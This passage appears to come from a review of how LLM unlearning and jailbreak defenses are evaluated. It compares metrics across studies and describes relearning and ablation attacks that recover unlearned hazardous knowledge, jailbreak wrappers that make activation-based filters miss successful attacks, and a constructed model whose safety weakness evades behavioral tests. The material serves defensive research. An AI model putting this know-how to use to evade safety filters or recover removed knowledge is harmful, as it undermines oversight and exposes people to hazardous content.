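Xu and colleagues classify forgetting by how far accuracy falls below the original model's, first after unlearning and again after a brief relearning phase. Forgetting is catastrophic if unlearning sharply lowers accuracy on both the forget set and the retain set, and non-catastrophic if retain accuracy barely changes. It is reversible if relearning brings forget accuracy back to about its original level, and irreversible if a large drop persists. These distinctions combine into four regimes, and the goal of unlearning is the irreversible, non-catastrophic one. Xu and colleagues set no numerical thresholds and concede that precise ones would depend on the method and task.

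For the internal side, they compare each layer of the unlearned model with the same layer of the original. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most. PCA similarity is the cosine between the top direction before and after unlearning. PCA shift is how far the layer's activations have moved within the plane of the original's top two directions, and averaging that movement over all layers gives the mean PCA distance. They also compute CKA, and the Fisher information of each weight θᵢ:

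Fᵢ = average over texts of (∂loss/∂θᵢ)²

A weight has a large value if a small change to it would greatly change the model's loss on those texts. All of these are static internal metrics.

A single unlearning request produced mild, reversible forgetting in the open model Yi-6B. Gradient ascent with a penalty for diverging from the original model on the retain set lowered forget accuracy from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, depending on the learning rate. One pass of fine-tuning on the forget set raised it back to about 77%. With plain gradient ascent, the CKA similarity between the unlearned and original models' representations stayed near 1 throughout.

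The runs with a hundred consecutive unlearning requests were more informative. The figures below are for gradient ascent and training on random labels.

| Method | Learning rate | Forget accuracy: unlearned → relearned | Retain accuracy: unlearned → relearned | Mean PCA distance after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 3×10⁻⁵ | 0.0% → 4.3% | 0.0% → 2.8% | – |
| Random labels | 5×10⁻⁶ | 0.1% → 80.8% | 0.4% → 65.3% | – |
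| Random labels | 3×10⁻⁶ | 0.4% → 80.5% | 0.7% → 65.3% | – |
| Gradient ascent | 3×10⁻⁵ | 0.0% → 2.1% | 0.0% → 1.8% | 133.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 5×10⁻⁶ | 9.1% → 80.0% | 6.2% → 65.0% | 11.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 3×10⁻⁶ | 16.8% → 80.8% | 14.4% → 65.2% | 9.6 |

The three random-label models are within half a point of each other on forget accuracy, yet relearning restored two of them completely and the third hardly at all. A forget score near zero therefore can't be used to tell whether relearning will restore a model. Mean PCA distance, which researchers can measure before any relearning, does seem to give some indication. It was more than ten times larger for the gradient ascent model that never recovered than for the two that did.

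This result supports the internal measure, but only to a limited extent. It covers three settings of one method, and forget accuracy ranks them in the same order. Every model in the table was also useless after unlearning, with retain accuracy of 14.4% at most, so knowing which ones can be repaired doesn't help much in choosing between methods that work.

Relearning on the forget set also teaches the model its contents. Four of the models ended above the original's 78.9%, which Xu and colleagues attribute to unlearning having sharpened the relevant features, but fine-tuning on the test material would explain it equally well. Retain-set accuracy is better evidence of suppression. It rose from almost nothing to about 65% even though the models relearned only forget-set text, which doesn't contain the retain-set material, so general ability had clearly survived. Separating surviving knowledge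 from new learning in the forget-set recovery would require comparison with a model retrained without the forget set.

Membership inference was also misleading in these runs. For gradient ascent at the highest learning rate, the attack's AUROC fell to 26.1% after unlearning, then rose to 74.5% after relearning, above the original model's 70.8%, while forget accuracy stayed at 2.1%. The attack averages the log-probabilities of the least likely tokens in a passage, and the AUROC measures only whether forget-set passages get higher averages than retain-set passages. Xu and colleagues explain that forget-set probabilities can recover faster than the others during relearning, which recreates the gap in a model that can no longer use the material.

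One proposed explanation for reversible forgetting is that small weight changes near the output can shift token probabilities greatly while leaving the deeper features intact. Larger changes spread over many layers compound, and the features don't come back. This explanation is more an intuition than a proof, because it rests on approximations for a simple feed-forward network, but it matches what happens in image classifiers when a method changes only the last layer.

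They found one case that looked close to ideal, when they combined gradient ascent with WAGLE, a technique that restricts updates to the most influential weights. Forget accuracy fell to 27.8% and recovered only to 31.5% after relearning, and the mean PCA distance was three times as large on the forget set as on the retain set. But the relearning data was unrelated text. In the team's main experiments, a tenth of the forget set had been enough to restore performance, and an attacker seeking hazardous knowledge could probably find some relevant text. Retain accuracy also dropped 14 points, so the label "non-catastrophic" understates the damage.

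### Where the update lands

A method can also fail by damaging knowledge close to its target. If someone unlearns bioweapons, the model should still know ordinary virology. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, check for this with three sets of text: the forget set, adjacent text from the same field that the model should keep, and general text from Wikipedia. On each set, they compute the Fisher information of every weight before and after unlearning and report the relative change, which they call the CoFi shift:

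CoFi shift = ‖F before − F after‖ / ‖F before‖ × 100%

They then assign each unlearned model to the first of these four classes that fits. A no-op has shifts below 1.5% on all three sets. A globally destructive update shifts general text by more than 1% and by at least three quarters of the larger of the other two shifts. Any remaining update is partially localized if it shifts the forget set more than the adjacent text, and collateral dominant otherwise.

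The team tested twelve methods on four models and three benchmarks. The table shows the CoFi shifts and relative accuracy losses for seven of the methods on WMDP, using Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Class | CoFi shift: forget / adjacent / general | Accuracy loss: forget / adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | partially localized | 7.05% / 6.04% / 0.24% | 48.4% / 27.9% |
| Adaptive-RMU | collateral dominant | 6.43% / 6.62% / 0.50% | 53.9% / 49.2% |
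| NPO | collateral dominant | 6.06% / 12.24% / 1.85% | 29.4% / 16.4% |
| SimNPO | collateral dominant | 6.56% / 11.62% / 2.20% | 32.0% / 22.9% |
| DPO | collateral dominant | 7.60% / 17.82% / 0.22% | 9.3% / 6.6% |
| Gradient ascent | globally destructive | 4.17% / 6.86% / 15.26% | 55.1% / 57.4% |
| LoKU+FILA | globally destructive | 14.21% / 14.41% / 12.20% | 58.9% / 59.0% |

RMU, Adaptive-RMU (which scales its target to each model's activations) and gradient ascent all cut the model's accuracy on the forget set by about half, but they fall into three different classes. Forget accuracy alone would not distinguish them.

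But a fuller behavioral test also separates them. Gradient ascent badly damages general accuracy, and Adaptive-RMU lowers accuracy on adjacent topics far more than RMU does. The internal measure also distinguishes RMU from Adaptive-RMU less clearly than their labels suggest. RMU's shift on adjacent text is 6.04% ± 1.19 points, and this interval overlaps the one for its shift on the forget set. Of the five methods that changed the model without wrecking it, only DPO has non-overlapping intervals for the two sets.

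The main conflict between the behavioral and internal metrics is over selectivity. Ataee and Triantafillou subtract the adjacent CoFi shift from the forget CoFi shift to get an internal gap, and do the same with the accuracy losses to get a behavioral gap. A larger gap means a more selective method. Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO and DPO have positive behavioral gaps and negative internal ones, so they appear selective behaviorally but not internally. Across all twelve methods, the two gaps are essentially uncorrelated. They rank 31 pairs of methods in the same order and 31 in the opposite order, with 4 ties, which gives a tau-b of exactly 0.

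The tau of zero is due in large part to seven of the twelve methods that nobody would choose, since three had no effect and four severely damaged the model. Among the remaining five, both gaps rank RMU first and DPO last. They reverse only the three pairs formed by Adaptive-RMU, NPO and SimNPO, and tau is 0.4. The two measures therefore disagree mainly about whether NPO or DPO is selective at all, which is a disagreement about verdicts rather than rankings. A team choosing one method would choose RMU on either measure.

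It isn't clear which verdict is right. DPO shifted adjacent text by nearly 18% but reduced the model's accuracy there by less than 7%. Ataee and Triantafillou say the accuracy test may have missed damage that would show up later, or the shift may have been harmless. They also say that CoFi measures a change in sensitivity and does not establish that knowledge has been removed.

Their relearning attack doesn't settle the question, because it tests the forgotten topic and not the adjacent ones. It did show that a method can localize forgetting without removing the knowledge. RMU, the most selective method, regained 27 points of forget accuracy after the attack, and Adaptive-RMU regained 30. Globally destructive models regained about one point at most, because they had collapsed. Across the eleven models attacked, those with a larger CoFi shift on the forget set tended to recover more (rank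 correlation 0.65). Part of this correlation is trivial, because the three no-ops had forgotten nothing and so had nothing to regain. Between RMU and Adaptive-RMU, the original loss of forget accuracy correctly predicts which regains more, while the CoFi shift predicts the reverse.

The same method can fall into different classes depending on the model and the unlearning target. RMU was a no-op on Qwen3-32B, partially localized on the two Llama models and collateral dominant on Zephyr-7B. NPO was collateral dominant on WMDP, but when the target was a set of memorized books, it shifted the forget set by 13.29% and adjacent text by only 0.03%. On TOFU, almost every method was a no-op. Ataee and Triantafillou point out that undoing a light round of fine-tuning may need only a tiny change, so a near-zero shift on such a benchmark could mean either success or failure.

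### Behavioral metrics that disagree with each other

Rankings of unlearning methods can also disagree when all the metrics are behavioral. Fan and colleagues compared twelve methods on Llama-3 8B Instruct using only the models' outputs, and the ranking of the method families changed with the question format and the attack.

WMDP is normally scored by multiple choice. Fan and colleagues added an open-answer score, where the model writes a reply and a second model checks whether the reply entails the correct answer. NPO and RMU can have the same multiple-choice score and very different open-answer scores. On multiple-choice tests of general knowledge, NPO's side effects look about as small as RMU's, but NPO does much worse on tests that require writing, such as following instructions or solving math problems. NPO had flattened the model's logits so thoroughly that the model produced nonsense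 when asked about forgotten topics. As expected from how it works, refusal training looks weak on multiple choice. On open answers, the refusal methods vary widely, and DPO does best among them.

The output-probability methods (relatives of gradient ascent) generally rank first on forgetting alone. When Fan and colleagues considered forgetting and general ability together, using both formats, RMU's family ranked first and the output-probability methods ranked last, behind refusal training.

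The ranking also depended on the type of fine-tuning. The output-probability methods were generally more robust than RMU or refusal training to relearning on forget-set samples. After fine-tuning on unrelated tasks, the order could reverse, with models unlearned with NPO regaining more multiple-choice accuracy than those unlearned with RMU. The output-probability methods also resisted jailbreaks better, but Fan and colleagues suspect this is because the damaged models could no longer express much.

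Dorna and colleagues' ranking of eight methods on TOFU contains an even sharper reversal. They give each method two behavioral scores. The forgetting score is higher the less the model has memorized, and the privacy score is higher the more closely the model's membership inference results match those of the reference model. GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set, ranks first on forgetting (0.97) and last on privacy (0.003). Of the 28 pairs of methods, the two scores rank 5 in the same order and 20 in the opposite order, with 3 ties, giving a tau-b of −0.57.

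TOFU's reference model shows what went wrong, because it never saw the forgotten authors and still scores only 0.31 on forgetting. If forgetting scores are instead ranked by closeness to 0.31, the two metrics agree on 23 pairs and disagree on 2, and tau-b becomes +0.79. As with membership inference on image classifiers, the sign of the correlation depends on which score is treated as ideal. WMDP has no reference model to provide such a target.

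### Which output metrics hold up

Since the metrics disagree, Dorna and colleagues tested them. They trained 30 small language models on some form of the TOFU forget set, such as a biography or a paraphrase, and 30 similar models without it. They defined a metric's faithfulness as its AUROC in distinguishing the two groups.

They then took roughly 400 unlearned models and kept those that the metric counted as having forgotten and that were still usable. They relearned each on the forget set, did the same to a reference model, and compared how much the metric rose:

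relearning robustness = rise for the reference model / rise for the unlearned model, capped at 1

A low value means the unlearned model picked up the material faster than a model that had never seen it, so the unlearned model had passed the metric while still holding traces of the knowledge. A second test compressed the weights to four bits, which adds no knowledge, and checked whether the metric's result stayed the same. The overall score is a harmonic mean, so a metric has to do reasonably well on every component to score high.

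| Metric | Overall | Faithfulness | Robustness to compression | Robustness to relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| Exact memorization | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Truth ratio | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 |
| ROUGE (word overlap with the true answer) | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Membership inference (Min-K) | 0.67 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 |

Extraction strength was the most reliable of the twelve metrics. It measures how little of an answer a model must be given before it completes the rest word for word. Exact memorization, the share of an answer's tokens that the model predicts correctly in sequence, was second. Truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of true and false answers, best distinguished the two groups of models but did poorly under relearning. Most membership inference attacks were faithful but fragile, and Dorna and colleagues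 advise against relying on them alone.

These results come from a model with one billion parameters and invented facts, and the top metric changes in other settings. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) repeated the test with 13 metrics on a model that also processes images, and BLEU, another measure of word overlap, ranked first. Dorna and colleagues didn't test static internal metrics this way. They tried probing, but the probed models scored poorly on everything and showed no clear trend.

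### Whether internal measures predict attacks

Peleg and colleagues come closest to such a test using a model's internals. They take a question about a subject such as Harry Potter, swap the names for invented ones, and subtract the model's activations on the altered question from those on the original. These differences should point in similar directions across questions if the model knows the subject, and scatter if it doesn't. The team calls this scatter fragmentation. In all ten models they tried, the differences were more scattered for TOFU's fictitious authors than for Harry Potter.

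Fragmentation would be more useful if it predicted which unlearned models will reveal the knowledge under attack, which is harder than distinguishing what a model knows from what it never knew. To test this, the team applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects, then attacked the results in four ways: putting five worked examples in the prompt, searching for a string of characters that would trigger the answer (an attack called GCG), adding a steering vector, and running membership inference. Of the 36 correlations between nine internal measures and the results of the four attacks, 6 were significant after correction for multiple testing. One of the six is an algebraic restatement of another, and none involved membership inference.

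More scatter went with less recovery from worked examples (a correlation of −0.51) but more recovery from steering (+0.48, using an entropy-based measure of scatter). Peleg and colleagues suggest that worked examples need one coherent direction to revive, while a direct search may benefit from having many, but they say they haven't tested this. If they are right, ranking methods by fragmentation can't rank them by safety in general, because the order would have to be reversed for some attacks.

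They also compared their measures with the PCA and CKA measures of Xu and colleagues. Of 44 correlations, 11 were significant, and 3 of those involved the older measures. CKA did better than fragmentation on GCG but worse on worked examples and steering.

Even the significant results are hard to interpret. Fragmentation best predicts the results of the worked-examples attack, but that attack changed accuracy by only −3 to +2 questions out of 25. GCG never succeeded on the nine unmodified model-and-subject pairs, although those models still had the knowledge, and it often succeeded completely on unlearned ones, so its success is a questionable measure of what a model retains. The test for successful unlearning required a word-overlap score below 0.10 on the forget set, which the unmodified Llama-3 already met on two of the three subjects. On both Llama models, RMU left fragmentation within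 0.01 of the original's and hardly changed the word overlap. It had probably not unlearned much, so these runs can't show whether internal metrics overstate its effectiveness.

The published results for each run allow a more direct comparison, because the methods can be ranked within each model and subject by how little their answers overlap with the truth, by fragmentation, and by how well they resist steering. Of the resulting 86 pairs of methods, plain word overlap puts 66 in the same order as the steering attack and reverses 17. The team's distance-based measure of fragmentation matches 40 and reverses 45, which is no better than chance. Gradient ascent accounts for much of the difference, because it always ranks first or ties for first on overlap and always resists steering best. Without it, word overlap still agrees with the steering attack more often, matching 33 pairs and reversing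 17, compared with 22 and 28 for fragmentation. On this evidence, the simple behavioral score would have been a better guide to resistance to steering attacks than the internal one.

Intervention tests are better at showing that knowledge survived, because they recover it. Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai tried one such test, direction ablation, on RMU in 2024. The method takes the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on forget-set prompts, then deletes that direction from the unlearned model's activations as it runs. A 2026 replication applied this to six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP's biology questions. RMU cut that to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and ablation raised it to 53.9%. Deleting random directions had no comparable effect. These results are what one would expect if RMU scrambles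 the input to later layers but leaves those layers working.

NPO recovered slightly more by the same measure, from 26.6% to 56.4%, but the model wrote incoherent text regardless of the prompt. Fine-tuning on grade-school math also raised the scores, to 69.5% for RMU and 49.3% for NPO. Fan and colleagues found the opposite order for unrelated fine-tuning, though the RMU models may have been trained differently.

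The written replies lower the estimate of how much knowledge ablation recovered. When ablation changed a wrong answer to a right one, the RMU model's reasoning supported the new answer only 40% of the time. In most of the other cases, it contradicted the option the model had chosen.

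## Jailbreak defenses and internal scores for harmful requests

Jailbreak defenses try to stop users from reaching dangerous knowledge in a model, whereas unlearning tries to remove that knowledge. Some defenses fine-tune the model or add safety instructions to its prompt, and others are filters that block prompts or answers that look harmful. Researchers score most defenses by attack success rate. For filters that read a model's activations, they often use how well the filter's score separates harmful requests from benign ones. A filter can do very well on that test and still let through most of the attacks that work.

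### How researchers score a defense

Researchers calculate attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a judge counts as jailbroken, in several ways. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists three: averaging over several attempts at each request, counting a request as jailbroken if any of N attempts succeeds, and counting it if any of several versions of the attack succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate that when p is 1%, this chance reaches about 60% after 90 attempts. They also found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts can reverse a ranking. On the open model Vicuna, the rewriting attack initially had a success rate of 64%, compared with 32% for DeepInception. After they changed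 both, DeepInception's rate was 66% and rewriting's was 16%.

An attack's best single setting also fails on some requests that would succeed under its other settings. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that a developer who patches a model against the headline result may leave it vulnerable to those requests.

A model that refuses everything gets the best possible attack success rate, so researchers also count how often a defended model answers benign requests. In *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, Long, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, on a dataset that emphasizes refusals. The model then blocked 100% of the harmful queries in one benchmark but answered only 9% of the benign ones.

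An internal filter scores a prompt before the model writes anything. A classifier computes the score from some of the model's activations on the prompt, and the filter blocks the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers train the classifier on prompts labeled, for example, "harmful" or "safe", then set the threshold on benign prompts. For a 5% false positive rate, they choose the score that 5% of benign prompts exceed. Reading activations takes very little compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) estimates that a linear probe on a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

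### Harmful intent and successful attacks

The usual validation score for an internal filter is its harmful-intent AUROC, the chance that a harmful prompt scores above a benign one. Developers care more about whether the filter catches attacks that would otherwise succeed. Outcome AUROC is closer to measuring this, since it is the chance that a harmful prompt that gets a harmful answer scores above a harmful prompt that doesn't.

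Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, tested whether a good result on harmful intent implies a good result on outcomes. They took 100 harmful and 100 benign requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, and prepared each both in plain form and inside a wrapper, a fixed text intended to make the model comply. They applied each of five wrappers to equal numbers of harmful and benign requests, so intent could not be inferred from the wrapper. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered the harmful requests in both forms, and Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged the answers.

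A wrapper also changes the length and layout of a prompt, so a filter may read its signal from a different place. To prevent this, the team inserted three learned vectors at a fixed position before the user's text and measured how strongly 20 of the model's attention heads attended to them. A decision-tree classifier, trained on 2,000 labeled prompts from another dataset, converted these measurements into a score from 0 to 1. Llama generated all its answers without the inserted vectors.

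| | Plain requests | Wrapped requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 5 of 100 | 27 of 100 |
| Harmful-intent AUROC | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| Outcome AUROC | 0.128 | 0.220 |

Wrapping made harmful requests more than five times as likely to succeed and also made them score as safer. The reported effects imply that it lowered the average score of harmful requests by about 0.22 and raised that of benign requests by about 0.03.

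An outcome AUROC of 0.220 is much worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The 27 successful and 73 failed attacks form 1,971 pairs, and in about 78% of them the failed attack got the higher score. A filter built on this score therefore mostly blocks attacks that would have failed anyway. With a threshold meant to give 5% false positives (5.7% in practice), it blocked 42.5% of the failed attacks (31 of 73) but only 14.8% of the successful ones (4 of 27). Of the attacks it let through, 35% succeeded, compared with 27% with no filter. At a false positive rate of about 11%, it blocked 80.8% of the failed attacks and 29.6% of the successful ones.

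The filter still stopped about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would have at the same false positive rate. The reversed ranking explains only part of the missed attacks. Luo and colleagues attribute 53% of them to prompts that the filter would have missed even without a wrapper, 23% to the general drop in scores from wrapping, and 24%, or about five attacks, to the reversal. At the higher false positive rate, the reversal's share rises to 53%.

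The reversal held up in most of the team's checks. A version of the score that inserts nothing into the prompt had an outcome AUROC of 0.149. A second judge, the language model Qwen3-14B, counted only 14 successes, all among the original 27, and the outcome AUROC stayed at 0.220. Adjusting for which wrapper each prompt used raised it to 0.333, so differences between wrappers explain only part of the effect. The outcome AUROC was 0.359 on 350 jailbreak prompts from another collection and 0.313 across seven stronger attacks, although it was close to chance for some of those attacks.

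The team ran 23 such tests across combinations of models, attacks and judges. The confidence interval was entirely below 0.5 in 12 of them and entirely above 0.5 in none. But these tests reuse the same 200 requests, and the team estimates that together they provide only about as much evidence as 2.5 independent tests.

One simple explanation is that the score and the model's refusals depend on the same information. If Llama refuses the requests that its activations represent most clearly as harmful, the attacks that succeed will be those represented least clearly as harmful, and a score based on the same activations will rank them lowest. Results for another model, Mistral, fit this explanation. Mistral complied with 68 of the 100 plain harmful requests, so it can't have been refusing whatever looked harmful, and the score's outcome AUROC on Mistral was 0.491, close to chance.

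Luo and colleagues suggest instead that wrapping weakens the features that mark a request as harmful and separately changes whatever governs compliance. They call this a hypothesis because their tests can't isolate the cause. *HARC* (2026) gives it some support by finding that harmfulness and refusal are separable inside a model.

### The same activations with a different label

Llama's activations do contain information about which attacks will succeed. Luo and colleagues trained a second classifier on the same internal features, but changed the label from "harmful request" to "request that got a harmful answer". On wrapped requests not seen in training, this classifier reached an outcome AUROC of 0.930, compared with 0.220 for the original score. When it blocked as many prompts as the original filter, 6.2% of the harmful prompts that got through succeeded, compared with 35% for the original.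 The original score therefore did poorly because of the label it was trained on.

Changing the label may not be enough for a deployed filter. The new classifier's outcome AUROC was 0.875 on wrappers not in its training data, but only 0.725 on the 350 prompts from the other collection. A simple word-frequency model reached 0.651 on those prompts. Luo and colleagues also cite earlier work in which classifiers trained on success labels did worse than chance on unfamiliar kinds of attack. Part of the classifier's 0.930 AUROC comes from recognizing which wrapper a prompt uses, but a baseline that used only each wrapper's success rate scored 0.156 lower than the classifier. Under the stricter Qwen3 labels, the classifier's AUROC fell to 0.883, and the team could no longer show that it distinguished requests within the same wrapper.

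A success label is also specific to one model, one way of generating answers and one judge, so a developer would have to collect new labels for each new model. Labels for harmful intent don't have this problem, which may be why researchers use them.

### Choosing a filter

The reversal above concerns prompts, but a developer choosing between filters needs to rank the filters. Luo and colleagues report enough data to do this. The first five scores in this table come from a model's internals. Llama Guard is a separate model that reads the prompt as text.

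| Score | Harmful-intent AUROC, plain | Harmful-intent AUROC, wrapped | Outcome AUROC, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to three rare tokens | 0.961 | 0.760 | 0.195 |
| Attention to the system prompt | 0.956 | 0.828 | 0.145 |
| Attention, nothing inserted | 0.945 | 0.751 | 0.149 |
| Attention to three learned vectors | 0.936 | 0.803 | 0.220 |
| Evidence of refusal, layer by layer | 0.894 | 0.782 | 0.248 |
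| Llama Guard | 0.875 | 0.840 | 0.507 |

The six scores rank in nearly opposite orders by harmful-intent AUROC on plain prompts and by outcome AUROC. Of the 15 pairs, 2 keep the same order and 13 reverse, for a tau of −0.73. But the confidence intervals for the five internal scores' outcome AUROCs all overlap, so the order of those five means little. The only firm result is that Llama Guard ranks last on harmful intent and first on outcomes, where its AUROC of 0.507 is no better than chance. It may also have had an advantage on outcomes, since Llama Guard judged the answers too.

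Harmful-intent AUROC on wrapped prompts is a better guide to outcomes (tau = +0.33). A developer who has only intent labels should at least test filters on prompts that contain an attack.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) reports a second case. A probe on a middle layer had a harmful-intent AUROC of 0.933 and blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts, but it blocked none of 300 prompts from an attack adapted to the defenses. The highest score among those 300 was −10.5, below the threshold of −5.2.

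The same probe separated two collections of harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.792, so a probe can score well partly by detecting where prompts come from. Luo and colleagues found a similar artifact in their own score. Its AUROC was still 0.85 to 0.89 when they encoded only the harmful prompts as scrambled text, but fell to about 0.51 when they encoded the harmless prompts too, which suggests that the score had been detecting the encoding.

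AUROC also does not depend on the threshold, and a small change in the kind of prompt can make a threshold useless. Luo and colleagues set theirs for a 1% false positive rate on one dataset, but every JailbreakBench prompt scored below it, so the filter blocked none of them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* avoids the problem by first fixing the refusal rate at 0.1% of ordinary conversations, then comparing classifiers by attack success rate. Linear probes were competitive with fine-tuned classifiers. The probes read the whole exchange, including the model's answer, so they can respond to harmful text as it appears instead of predicting it from the prompt alone.

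A filter usually protects a model that already refuses many attacks, so blocking those same attacks adds little. The useful measure is the share of otherwise successful attacks that the filter stops at a fixed level of disruption to benign users. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defenses that inspect prompts, reports this share for monitors separately from how often they raise an alarm.

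### A weakness that static tests missed

A probe trained on the right label can still miss a weakness that doesn't show in the activations it reads. To show that this can happen, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026), in *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, made altered versions of three small safety-trained models. Each altered version refuses harmful requests as the original does, but easily stops refusing when someone disturbs its internal state. They ran the same tests on the original and altered versions.

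| Test (original / altered) | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers to direct requests | 0% / 0% | 2% / 0% | 13% / 5% |
| Static probe, unsafe–safe score gap | 0.995 / 0.994 | 0.997 / 0.995 | 0.989 / 0.988 |
| Harmful answers under an optimized perturbation | 3% / 54% | 9% / 86% | 48% / 82% |
| Harmful answers under steering | 0% / 96% | 8% / 83% | 17% / 88% |
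| Fine-tuning steps to 80% harmful answers | 10 / 5 | 16.7 / 5 | 25 / 5 |
| Latent Vulnerability Score | 0.22 / 0.56 | 0.23 / 0.71 | 0.08 / 0.22 |

The behavioral test and the static probe did not distinguish the altered models from the originals, but every intervention test did. Steering is the least independent of these tests because the team knew the layer and direction in which the altered models were weak. The optimized perturbation did not use that direction. Random perturbations of the same size produced harmful answers at most 12% of the time, so the altered models were not simply fragile to any perturbation.

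The Latent Vulnerability Score measures how much safety a model loses for a given disturbance. Let y be the model's ordinary answer to a prompt x, and y′ its answer after the team adds a perturbation δ to one layer's activations. A separate model gives each answer a harmlessness score S. Then

LVS(x) = max(0, S(y) − S(y′)) / (log(1 + ‖δ‖) + 0.0001)

and a model's score is the median over prompts. A higher score means a more vulnerable model. The altered versions scored 2.5 to 3.1 times as high as the originals, although for Qwen the confidence interval for the average paired difference includes zero.

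The score has to be read alongside the model's ordinary behavior. An openly harmful model scores near zero because it has no safety left to lose, so ranking by the score alone would put it among the safest. The score also depends on the scale of a model's activations, so Jiang and colleagues use it only to compare versions of one model.

The result applies to the specific tests used, not to all static or behavioral tests. The probe read activations while the model processed an answer and distinguished refusals from compliance. The original and altered models both refuse, so it is unsurprising that the probe treated them alike. But at the last token of the prompt, the altered models' middle-layer activations were at 0.98 or 0.99 on an axis where the original model is at 0 and an openly harmful one is at 1. A static metric that read that position along that axis could have caught them, but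 finding the axis requires a harmful version of the model for comparison, which an auditor would not normally have.

The GCG attack, a stronger behavioral test that searches for trigger text, also distinguished the two versions of Llama. It succeeded on 52% of requests to the altered version and 16% of those to the original. The ordinary jailbreak test used only 15 prompts and gave no consistent result across the three models.

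Jiang and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof that a model like this is possible, and they make no claim about how often ordinary training produces one. They also audited five released models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, four with safety training and one without as a control. None of the four had a weakness like the constructed one. The clearest sign of such a weakness was in Qwen2.5-7B, which gave harmful answers to 16 of 60 requests under steering and to 8 under a random push of the same size.

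On these released models, testing with direct requests gives a ranking consistent with the more laborious tests, steering and an optimized perturbation. The rates of harmful answers to direct requests were 0%, 0%, 3%, 15% and 73%. With steering, the rates for the models in the same order were 0%, 0%, 8%, 27% and 80%. The optimized perturbation doesn't reverse any pair either. This is weak evidence because there are only five models, one of them unsafe by design, but it gives no reason to expect frequent reversals among ordinary models.

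### What defenses change inside a model

Long and colleagues compared defenses by their effect on a model's tendency to refuse. Under each defense, they asked LLaVA-1.5-13B whether it would comply with a query or refuse, and recorded the probability it gave to refusing. They treat this as a view of the model's internal preference, but the number comes from output probabilities, so it is still a behavioral metric. They then calculated two changes from the undefended model:

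mean shift = average refusal probability with the defense − average without it

distance change = gap between harmful and benign queries with the defense − gap without it

The "gap" is a distance between the distributions of refusal probability for harmful and benign queries. Safety instructions and safety fine-tuning mostly produced a mean shift, raising refusal for both kinds of query. Defenses that restate the query before answering it widened the gap. Random noise in the input had little effect on the mean or the gap.

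Widening the gap stopped few additional harmful answers, even though it sounds like the better kind of defense. On the benchmark used for this analysis, the undefended model refused 10% of harmful queries. Restating the query's intention raised the refusal rate to 11%, and captioning the image first raised it to 12%. Putting example refusals in the prompt, a mean-shift defense, raised it to 25%, and the model still answered 96% of benign queries. The only restating method that came close, at 22%, discarded the image and left the model answering slightly fewer benign queries.

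Asking a model whether it would refuse is an imperfect substitute for watching what it does. Ranking the defenses by stated refusals and by actual refusals gave a rank correlation of only 0.59, or 0.64 when the team raised the probability that counts as a refusal from 0.5 to 0.7. The model was more cautious when judging a query than when answering it, and the defenses widened that difference. Combined defenses can also be stronger than their separate results suggest. Adding example refusals to fine-tuning raised the share of harmful queries blocked from 13% to 56%. However, the combination answered only 70% of the benign queries in a second benchmark, where those queries look risky.

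Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) examined activations directly in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*. Latent adversarial training fine-tunes a model while perturbing its activations, to make its safe behavior more robust. The researchers applied it to Llama 2 7B and compared the result with the standard chat model and with a version trained with perturbations only to the input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer.

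For each version, they took the differences between activations on harmful and harmless requests and measured how much of their variance lay along the top two directions, which is a static internal metric. For an intervention test, they deleted the model's refusal direction from its activations and counted how often it still refused.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Variance in top two directions | Refusals after deleting the model's own direction |
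|---|---|---|
| Embedding adversarial training | 48.6% | 38.1% |
| Standard safety training | 54.2% | 20.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | about 74% | 16.9% |

Abbas and colleagues expected latent adversarial training to spread refusal over many directions and make it harder to delete, but it had the opposite effect. The method that changed the representation of refusal the most gave no extra protection against this attack. It may have made the model slightly more vulnerable, although the confidence intervals for the last two versions overlap.

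If a spread-out representation is better, the internal metric and the intervention test rank the three versions identically, and tau is 1. If a concentrated one is better, as the word "improves" in the title suggests, they rank the versions in opposite order, and tau is −1. With three items, each result would occur by chance one time in six.

The ranking also depends on what information the attacker has. Latent adversarial training made the model more robust to deleting a direction computed from the standard model. But an attacker who has the trained model's weights can compute the direction from that model instead, so the less favorable result from that test is the relevant one for openly released models.

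### When the judge changes the ranking

All these attack success rates depend on the method used to judge whether an answer is harmful. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 requests and scored the results in three ways. The simplest, keyword matching, counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second uses a fine-tuned classifier. In the third, the language model Qwen3-30B checks whether an answer refuses and rates how specific and convincing it is.

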